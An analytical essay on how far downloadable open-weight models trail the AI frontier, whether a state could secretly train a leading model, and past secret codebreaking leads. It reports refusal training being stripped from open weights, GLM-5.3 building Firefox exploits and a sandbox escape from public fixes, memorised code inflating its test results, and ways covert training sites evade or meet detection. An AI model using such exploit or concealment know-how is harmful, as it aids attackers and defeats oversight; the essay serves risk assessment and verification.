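The easiest way for a malicious actor to get a capable model is to download one. Several companies, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of their strongest models. The best of these models sets a minimum for the AI capabilities available to any group with enough chips to run it, whatever else the group has stolen or built.

A single server can have enough chips to run GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, half the memory of a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. People without a server can run smaller models at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier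 within a year.

A model can be in wide public use while its developer is unknown. Z.ai first offered Flash anonymously, as Ox Alpha, and the model became popular before the company confirmed it was the developer.

A developer's monitoring, filters and bans don't reach copies of its model that other people run, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but someone with the weights can often undo this easily. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while the model kept most of its normal abilities. An attacker may not need to weaken them. The security company Irregular tested the unaltered GLM-5.3 on 13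 hacking scenarios in simulated networks, and the model refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

### The leading open-weight models

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models with 46 points, although Moonshot did not release the weights until early November, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported. Of the models people could download in October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored highest.

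By late November at least eleven closed models had scored higher than K3.1 Pro's 46, so it was twelfth at best. It was 14 points behind third place and 19 behind Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Arena's voters rank these models even lower. The table shows each model's November rank among all models. Most ranks come from ITHome's list for the last full week of the month, but GLM-5.3's comes from the list a week earlier and MiMo's from the mid-November list.

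| Model | Developer | Arena, overall | Arena, building web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 22nd | 23rd |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 27th | 17th |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 30th | not listed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | not listed | 22nd |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | not listed | 28th |

We can't use Arena scores to measure how many months behind these models are. GLM-5.3 has the same score as Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May, but Opus 4.6 from February scores well above both. Users may prefer the older model's style.

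### Measuring the gap in months and in points

The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model can be measured in points, by comparing their scores on the same day, or in months, by finding how long ago closed models first passed the open-weight model's score.

In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, has an ECI score of 151.6. The closed frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind. The best closed model on the day K2.6 came out was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, which put K2.6 6.1 points behind. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4. The gap in points rose to 7.8, while the gap in months barely changed.

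Epoch repeated this comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and the average lag was four months. At the 14 to 15 points a year by which the frontier has recently risen, however, 8 points should take longer than four months:

lag in months = 12 × 8 ÷ 15 = 6.4, or 12 × 8 ÷ 14 = 6.9

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for when one model has caught up with another. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably worse can pass this test. If K2.6 passed it against GPT-5.2 Pro, for instance, the lag on K2.6's release day would fall from five months to two and a half,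 because GPT-5.2 Pro's successors didn't take the lead until February.

When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. The small remaining difference is partly because models improve in steps. On the day Gemini 3 Pro was released, a model with K2.6's score would have been zero days behind the frontier but almost two points below it.

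Six months is the better figure for judging rank, since a model has to beat its competitors to rank above them. The four-month figure is more cautious because it is based on the most recent closed model that isn't clearly better than the open-weight one. Someone planning defences might reasonably prefer it, since it allows for the open-weight model being better than it looks.

### Other estimates of the lag

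Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was about three months, so the lag seems to have grown slightly. Epoch AI found a larger gap between American and Chinese models, which averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 between 2023 and December 2025. This comparison includes closed Chinese models and leaves out open-weight models from other countries, such as Meta's Llama series, which were the best open models early in the period. A Chinese agency that could use the best model of any Chinese company would have been about seven months behind the public frontier on average.

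Another way to measure the lag is to pick a score on one benchmark, say 40%, and count the months between the first closed model to pass it and the first open-weight model to do so. A May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks using this method found a lag of four to six months on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch's index doesn't separate the two kinds, so its average may hide a similar difference.

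AISI tested only hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested whole attacks on simulated networks. One attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for it. On this attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and usually stalled after step 11.

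AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The networks also had no defenders watching for intruders. But a criminal needs to complete a whole attack, so the network test's longer lag may be more relevant to actual harm. Together, the two tests put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

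Two months later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company let the model practise in controlled environments. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai's own tests put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting flaws (84.5% against 83.8%). It was much worse at turning flaws into attacks, completing 130 tasks in a six-hour test while Mythos 5 completed 247.

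Kumari reports that in Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and the older Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference could be chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview four months before GLM-5.3, so the lag on this test was about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants people to worry about open weights, but the result also makes its restricted model look less special.

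A single benchmark can make a specialised model look closer to the frontier than it is. Epoch's hacking index combines several benchmarks, and by October it showed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On an unrelated Epoch test, in which models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, the best open-weight models were about seven months behind.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
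|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability, 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability, generous matching | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability, strict matching | 6 months |
| Score-by-score timing, May 2026 | public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Score-by-score timing, May 2026 | private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4–7 months |
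| Epoch AI, September 2026 | reasoning about photos | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 months |

### Contaminated tests, selective reporting and cost

A model can score well on a test because the answers were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Contamination affects estimates of the lag if it is more common among open-weight models, and Epoch thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to public tests.

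The clearest example comes from Irregular, which planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can look for where the altered version differs. This wouldn't help it find a real flaw, because the original contains that flaw too. But Irregular saw closed models do the same, so its finding casts doubt on this type of test more than on GLM-5.3's rank.

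Artificial Analysis' new index shows roughly how large the effect could be. When the company switched to mostly private tests in October, the lead of closed models over open-weight ones grew from 3 points to 12. Some of that growth may come from the new kinds of coding and science tasks the company also added.

Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of sending the questions to the developer. If the host has set up the model badly, it scores lower than it should.

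News reports tend to emphasise the tests on which an open-weight model does well. In early November PYMNTS wrote that the gap had narrowed again, and noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Astra led by 11 points on Artificial Analysis' broader index. Both results can be correct, but a developer or journalist who can choose from twenty tests will nearly always find one that suggests a model has caught up.

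Open-weight models also cost less to run, which the scores don't show. For hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a forty-fifth as much. An attacker can use the saving to try again. Suppose a cheap model succeeds in 5% of attempts and an expensive one in 60%. For the price of one attempt with the expensive model, the attacker gets 45 with the cheap one, and if these are independent, the chance of at least one success is

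1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90%

The advantage disappears if the cheap model can't do the task or if failed attempts alert the target. It is greatest when attackers can practise on a private copy of the software, as they can when looking for browser flaws. Not all open-weight models are that cheap. AISI estimated that each task cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6.

### What GLM-5.3 did to Firefox

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an attacker could use GLM-5.3 to exploit the flaws revealed by security fixes before those fixes reached users. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix as soon as a programmer adds it to the code, but users remain exposed until the next release. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), Epoch told the model which version of Firefox to attack and gave it the public code changes made since that version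 came out. The model had to identify which changes fixed security flaws and build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer.

It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch spent around $100,000.

The six successes are less independent than they look, because the model escaped Firefox's protective "sandbox" each time by rediscovering the same previously unpublished flaw. Mozilla closed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it, so an attacker would now need to find another. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* cautions that Epoch prepared the environment and set the conditions in advance, so the result doesn't mean that anyone could repeat the attack.

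The study still shows that a model months behind the frontier can be dangerous. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes, which Axios covered in June in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The two tests defined success differently, so they don't give an exact lag. But by October, people could do this kind of work with a downloadable model that no developer could switch off.

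### Adding the developers' internal lead

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders had tested. Developers also have unreleased models that are usually about three points better, or roughly two and a half months ahead. The full lag behind the best model in existence is therefore

total lag = open-weight lag + internal lead

Epoch's strict figure gives a total of about 8.5 months (6 + 2.5), and the figures for private benchmarks give 10.5 to 12.5 months. If a developer had just made an eight-point jump like Mythos Preview, instead of a three-point one, its internal lead alone would be over six months.

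Claim D, however, compares a malicious actor's model with the third-best model, not the best. In the earlier example, three developers each had an internal model three points better than their released one, and the third-best model overall only equalled the best released model. The two adjustments cancel out in that case, so a downloaded model is about as far behind the third-best model in existence as it is behind the public frontier. The lag would be longer if one developer had several strong internal models.

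A smaller correction accounts for the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for safety tests, and Moonshot planned an 11-day delay for Kimi K3. The companies have their models before anyone else can download them.

Some malicious actors have almost certainly downloaded a leading open-weight model, because the weights are free and many groups have the necessary chips. Whether this makes claim D true depends on how much lag we allow. The answers below are rough judgements based on the estimates above.

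| Allowed lag behind the third-best model | Is a downloaded model enough for claim D? |
|---|---|
| 12 months | Almost certainly |
| 9 months | Probably |
| 6 months | Doubtful in general, about even for hacking |
| 3 months | Very unlikely |
| 1 month | No |

If the allowed lag is three months or less, a malicious actor would need to steal or train a better model. Open-weight models currently add almost no support to claims A and B, because the best of them ranks far below third place.

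### The case for open weights as a defence

The same models also help people who fix software. According to eWeek, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. Many of these projects depend on volunteers who can't pay for an expensive model and may not qualify for a restricted one. An open-weight model lets them search their own code cheaply.

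AISI lists other benefits of open-weight models. A hospital or bank can run one on its own machines without sending private data to a developer, and can adapt the model to its needs. The developer can't later change or withdraw it, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including some of AISI's own.

Closed models can provide part of these defensive benefits without giving attackers the same tool. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. A restricted model helps fewer defenders, but its developer can cut off a user who misuses it.

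Defenders benefit from the months before open-weight models catch up only if they use that time to find flaws, repair them and get the updates installed. In Epoch's test, GLM-5.3 learned where to look from the published fixes, so a defender who publishes a fix well before shipping the update can make an attack easier. Epoch advises software makers to shorten that gap, and to avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine.

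## Whether a leading model could be trained in secret

Claim A is that a malicious actor has built the third-best model itself. It would have had to obtain many chips, the electricity to run them and people who know how to train a model, all without being noticed. We can estimate how many chips it would have needed and then ask who could get them.

### How many chips training takes

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a useful yardstick because there is an outside estimate of its training compute. Epoch AI puts it at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but labels the figure speculative.

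Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40% of this speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip then completes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹ FLOP

and the number of chips needed is

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.46 × 10²¹ ≈ 145,000

At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and the rest of the server, they draw about 220 megawatts (MW).

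Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year, with a plausible range of two to six. But developers also keep training larger models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that the compute used for frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. If that growth had continued for the 16 months after Grok 4, a leading model in November 2026 would have needed about six times Grok 4's compute.

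| Case | Compute (FLOP) | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 in 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 220 MW |
| Matching Grok 4 a year later, needs cut by 3 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 | 72 MW |
| Matching Grok 4 a year later, needs cut by 6 | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 24,000 | 36 MW |
| A frontier model in late 2026, if the trend held | 3 × 10²⁷ | 870,000 | 1,300 MW |

Nobody outside the companies has a good compute estimate for the closed models of 2026, so the last row could be far off. The middle rows are too low for claim A, because a model that matched Grok 4 would no longer rank near the top. Grok 4 had an ECI score of 147, and a newcomer in September 2026 needed about 166 to rank third overall.

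More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, either. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's, yet GPT-5 scored three points higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025 with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. By the same arithmetic, 1,200 chips could have trained it in 100 days. Moonshot had four more months than xAI, and if the American accusations of distillation are true, it also benefited from compute that other companies had paid for. Even so, Google's best model that month was nine points ahead of Moonshot's, so Kimi K2 Thinking shows that following the frontier can take very little compute but is weak evidence of how much it takes to get there first.

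The table also counts only one successful run, and developers need many experiments before it. These vary enormously in size, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). About half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to lead has to run large experiments too.

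A secret project could use fewer chips by training for longer. Training Grok 4 over 270 days would take about 54,000 chips and 80 MW. Epoch estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. At 15 ECI points a year, the frontier would also rise by 11 points during those nine months.

### Who could assemble them

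xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with about 200,000 chips, so an estimate of 145,000 is at least the right size. Its successor, Colossus 2, is the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares it with a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has 7% of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips' computing power as a number of H100s. Colossus 2 must therefore have about 1.2 million, enough even for the last row of the table.

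Epoch expects the Horinger site to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, almost exactly what Grok 4 needed. By then it will have cost $13.3 billion. It will use 351 MW, more than the same computing power would need with Nvidia's more efficient chips.

No criminal group could afford to buy the chips. Renting them is much cheaper. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, Grok 4's training would cost about $700 million and the 24,000-chip version about $115 million. A very rich criminal group might find the smaller sum, but it would also need expert staff and a cloud company willing to rent out 24,000 chips without asking what they were for. The model from this smaller run would still rank far below third place.

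A large company or a rich smaller state could afford the chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves about 18% for everybody else. Smaller states also depend on American chips, and the United States is tightening its export rules. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that advanced chips bound for five countries will need export licences, with some exceptions.

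The United States could obviously train a leading model in secret, and so could China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates of China's computing power, made by two colleagues who didn't share their numbers. One counted chips, including those in Western computers that Chinese companies rent, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing power China's AI services need and got 2.8 million. The article warns that both estimates could be wrong and agree only by chance.

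Training Grok 4 would occupy about 5% of China's 2.7 million chips for 100 days, which a determined government could easily arrange. The 870,000 chips in the last row would be almost a third of the total, and Chinese companies would notice the loss.

China's own factories can't quickly change this. Feith, in an article for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Epoch, which compares Huawei only with Nvidia, puts the share below 4%. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped chips for Google equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, equal to nearly three-quarters of China's total stock.

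### Chips that reached China illegally

Official sales figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, twice the number that Grok 4 needed.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to smuggle AI technology. According to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), they allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers and diverted at least $510 million worth to China. If the allegations are true, this single operation moved about 15,000 chips, assuming a price of $35,000 per chip. Prosecutors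 did not charge Super Micro, which said the men had broken its rules.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with smuggling, though customs records can also differ for innocent reasons. Chinese users may also have access to chips outside China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

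The figures show that a government could acquire enough chips for a large training run without any of them appearing in an official sales record. This doesn't mean a secret project exists, because Chinese companies also want Nvidia chips for ordinary products, and many separate buyers probably hold the smuggled ones.

### How a secret project might be noticed

Most research on finding hidden AI projects comes from people who want governments to agree on limits to AI and need ways to catch anyone who breaks them. Many of their methods require inspectors inside data centres, and no agreement today gives anyone the right to carry out such inspections. Other methods work at least partly without the suspect's cooperation.

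*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judges tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because very few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all advanced AI processors, and that only three firms make the fast memory these processors need.

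But nobody has tracked most existing chips since they left the factory. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It is nearly seven times the number Grok 4 needed, although one owner is very unlikely to have them all.

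Knowing who bought the chips also doesn't reveal what they are used for. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't learn how China uses computing power unless it requires suppliers to identify their customers.

**Buildings and cooling.** AI chips produce a lot of heat, so large sites need unusual cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, that nobody is trying to hide. They rely on one study, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. The cooling equipment at a 1,000-chip site looks like that of a hospital or hotel.

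Every row of the table is above 10 MW, so a single site of the required size should be visible in satellite images. Analysts estimated Horinger's size from satellite images and its cooling equipment, for example. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberately hiding a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that nobody can rule it out. They also say that researchers haven't studied deliberate concealment enough to know its limits.

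Distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, makes satellite searches less useful because no single building has to be large enough for the whole job. Scher and Thiergart give this as one of their main reasons for tracking chips instead.

In practice, analysts also miss many sites that nobody has hidden. The facilities in Epoch's public catalogue held only 15% of the world's AI chips when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote. Epoch acknowledged in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. Coverage of China is worse, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because little information about them is public.

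**Electricity.** A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike an office. The company supplying a 220 MW load would easily notice it, but other customers have similar patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 MW, as well as metal smelters and chemical plants. Power use can therefore help confirm a suspicion but can't identify an AI project on its own. A foreign analyst also needs the power company's records, which a hostile government wouldn't provide.

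Power measurements can reveal more if investigators can take them on site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a meter outside the chips could detect training on a system whose operator claimed it was only running finished models. This would help inspectors check a known site but not find an unknown one.

Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If several dozen well-known researchers changed jobs without explanation and stopped publishing and attending conferences, their colleagues would probably notice. Nuclear inspectors already read scientific journals for similar clues, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. But this method has become less useful because many leading researchers work for companies that publish little. A secret project could also rely on capable people who were never well known.

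Staff can also reveal a secret project. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find one and proposes cash rewards, plus asylum for informants and their families. Both would matter to someone inside a military laboratory, who risks far more than an employee in California. Whistleblowing will become less effective if AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will then know about the project.

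In August 2026, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analysed a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed his company's computing resources and model training in detail. Even a company at the centre of Chinese AI policy couldn't keep this information private. A military project would be less likely to leak, because it would have stricter rules and fewer people would hear such discussions.

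Intelligence agencies can combine satellite images with intercepted messages, financial records and informants. Scher still expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because its only notable physical traces are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say that public information doesn't show how much the agencies can detect.

These methods are much stronger together. If four of them each had a 50% chance of exposing a project, and the chances were independent, all four would fail only

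0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

of the time. They aren't independent if one government controls the power company, the building site and the press, so the real figure would be higher. An agency that found a project might also keep its discovery secret. The lack of public evidence for a hidden Chinese project is therefore weaker evidence than that calculation suggests, because it doesn't tell us what American intelligence knows.

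### Known organisations with unknown models

A publicly known company can keep its models secret. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had not released any model by mid-2026. The America First Policy Institute wrote that the US government therefore had no visibility into the company. Outsiders don't know how its best model would rank. There is no public evidence that the company means harm, so a strong model there wouldn't make claim A true, but would give a malicious newcomer one more competitor to beat.

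A military or intelligence agency could also train its own model or adapt a commercial one on classified computers. Adapting one is far cheaper, and outsiders would have almost no way to detect it. The result would be a variant of somebody else's model, which fits claim B better than claim A.

The American government's behaviour suggests that it doesn't have a better model than the companies do. Executive Order 14409 asks companies for early access to their models, and the America First Policy Institute warns that a thief who stole an undisclosed model could get better hacking abilities than the government has. The evidence isn't strong, since agencies would want to test commercial models even if they had a better one, and a think tank may not know about classified work.

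*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines what a national project would take. It draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, former government hackers, AI company executives and data centre designers. It concludes that such a project would be hard to set up and secure, and treats it as a future possibility for the United States. People disagree about whether an American or Chinese agency would count as a malicious actor.

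Chinese developers may also have better models than they release. Moonshot says it deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. But to match Gemini 4 Carbon in general ability, Moonshot would need an internal model that scores 14 points higher than K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. Chinese companies also need customers. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Withholding a model good enough to compete with the Americans would therefore be expensive, and only the state would have a good reason to pay for it.

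### The case for a hidden project near the top

Training a leading model in secret would take only a small share of China's resources. A government could run a project the size of Grok 4's on a twentieth of the country's AI chips. It might need even fewer if it started from a downloaded open-weight model, used the best published methods, and drew on stolen code or trained on another model's answers. The Kimi K2 Thinking figures suggest that a skilled Chinese team can do a lot with very little compute.

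The project also wouldn't need a hidden building. Epoch told 404 Media that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. Analysts could spot the right site in satellite images and estimate its size correctly, yet still assume that it served ordinary customers. Researchers have proposed many ways to check what a known site is used for, but most need access that a government with a secret project would refuse.

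*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, by bedwards, suggests that a military complex under construction in southwest Beijing could hide an AI data centre. The complex is about ten times the size of the Pentagon and shows signs of building underground, and bedwards argues that its official purpose would explain the guards and secrecy. This is speculation, since a command centre would also be large, guarded and partly underground. But the example does show that a state has places where satellites and curious employees would learn little.

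China's government also has a motive to train a model in secret. If its leaders believe that AI will decide future wars, it would be strange for them to leave building the best Chinese models entirely to companies that publish their weights. A project that began in 2024 would have had time to build a data centre and train several models.

### The case against

Keeping the project secret would probably be easier than building a good enough model. The model would have to be better than all but two of the models at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and every other developer, including unreleased ones. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model at the frontier since 2023. China's best companies recruit openly, learn from millions of users and have strong reasons to show what they can do, but they are still months behind. A secret project would draw on the same researchers and the same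 limited supply of chips, with fewer colleagues to learn from and no customers to expose the model's mistakes.

xAI's results show how little hardware guarantees. It has the use of the largest AI data centre in the world and doesn't need to hide anything, but in October its Grok 4.7 was 26 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. If 1.2 million H100-equivalents don't buy third place, 145,000 in secret are unlikely to. A hidden team could be much better than xAI at using its chips, as Moonshot seems to be, but it would have to outdo Moonshot by a wide margin as well.

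The shortage of computing power also gets worse over time. According to Epoch, the AI computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and most of it goes to American companies. A secret project that had enough chips to compete in 2025 would need far more by the end of 2026, and every large purchase could expose it.

A hidden project might still rank highly in one field. A military laboratory that cared only about hacking could use all its compute for that, and its model might come close to the top three on hacking tests while scoring poorly on others. Z.ai's results with GLM-5.3 make this more plausible than a hidden model that leads in general ability.

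Suppose there is a 30% chance that the Chinese state has a large secret project, and a 5% chance that such a project has produced one of the three best general models. Both numbers are guesses. The chance of a hidden Chinese model in the top three would then be

0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%

Someone who found the case for a hidden project convincing might raise the first number to 80%, but the result would still be only 4%. The second number matters more, because it could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 15%, and evidence about buildings or power lines does little to narrow that range. For a criminal group, both numbers are so small that claim A is practically impossible. A smaller state might find the money, but it would have to solve the same research problem with fewer experts and less access to chips than China.

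## Secret leads in codebreaking, from GCHQ in the 1970s to the encryption reports of 2026

Cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, is the best-documented case of secret research getting ahead of public research. Intelligence agencies have employed mathematicians for decades and forbidden them to publish, but we can now date some of their discoveries. From those dates we can see how long a secret lead can last, and so how seriously to take the idea that a state secretly has a leading AI model.

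### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in an internal report in January 1970 that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them.

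Ellis had no practical way to do this. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in November 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes only the product, n. A sender turns the message into a number m and sends

c = mⁿ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who knows the two primes can easily recover m. Nobody else can, unless they find the primes from n, and no fast way of doing that was known. In January 1974 a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described how two people could agree on a key over an open line, and he wrote up a simpler version in August 1976.

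Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and Williamson's simpler method that November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in April 1977 with RSA, which is Cocks's method with a freely chosen power in place of n. GCHQ was almost seven years ahead on the idea and about three and a half years ahead on the working system.

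These figures count from publication, which slightly overstates GCHQ's lead. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had worked out his own scheme in 1974 but couldn't get it published until 1978. GCHQ also seems to have made little use of its discovery, and admitted to it only in December 1997, 21 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper.

### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with advice from the National Security Agency, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The cipher scrambles data with eight substitution tables. IBM and the agency wouldn't explain how they had chosen the tables, and critics suspected a hidden weakness.

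In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the coded versions differ. Differences that turn up more often than expected by chance reveal parts of the key. The method was very effective against several other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well.

Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. The team knew of the attack by 1974 and chose the tables to withstand it. IBM kept quiet after talks with the NSA, because publishing the design rules would have revealed a technique that worked against many countries' ciphers. The lead was at least 16 years. Outsiders had noticed that something was being hidden, but wrongly guessed that it weakened DES.

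### The forged certificate in Flame

In May 2012, security researchers discovered Flame, a program that spied on computers in the Middle East. It spread partly by posing as a Microsoft update. To do this, its makers exploited a weakness in MD5, an old hash function. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. A digital signature covers only that fingerprint, so it is also valid for any other file with the same fingerprint. Flame's makers built two certificates with matching fingerprints, got Microsoft's licensing system to sign the harmless one, and copied the signature to the other.

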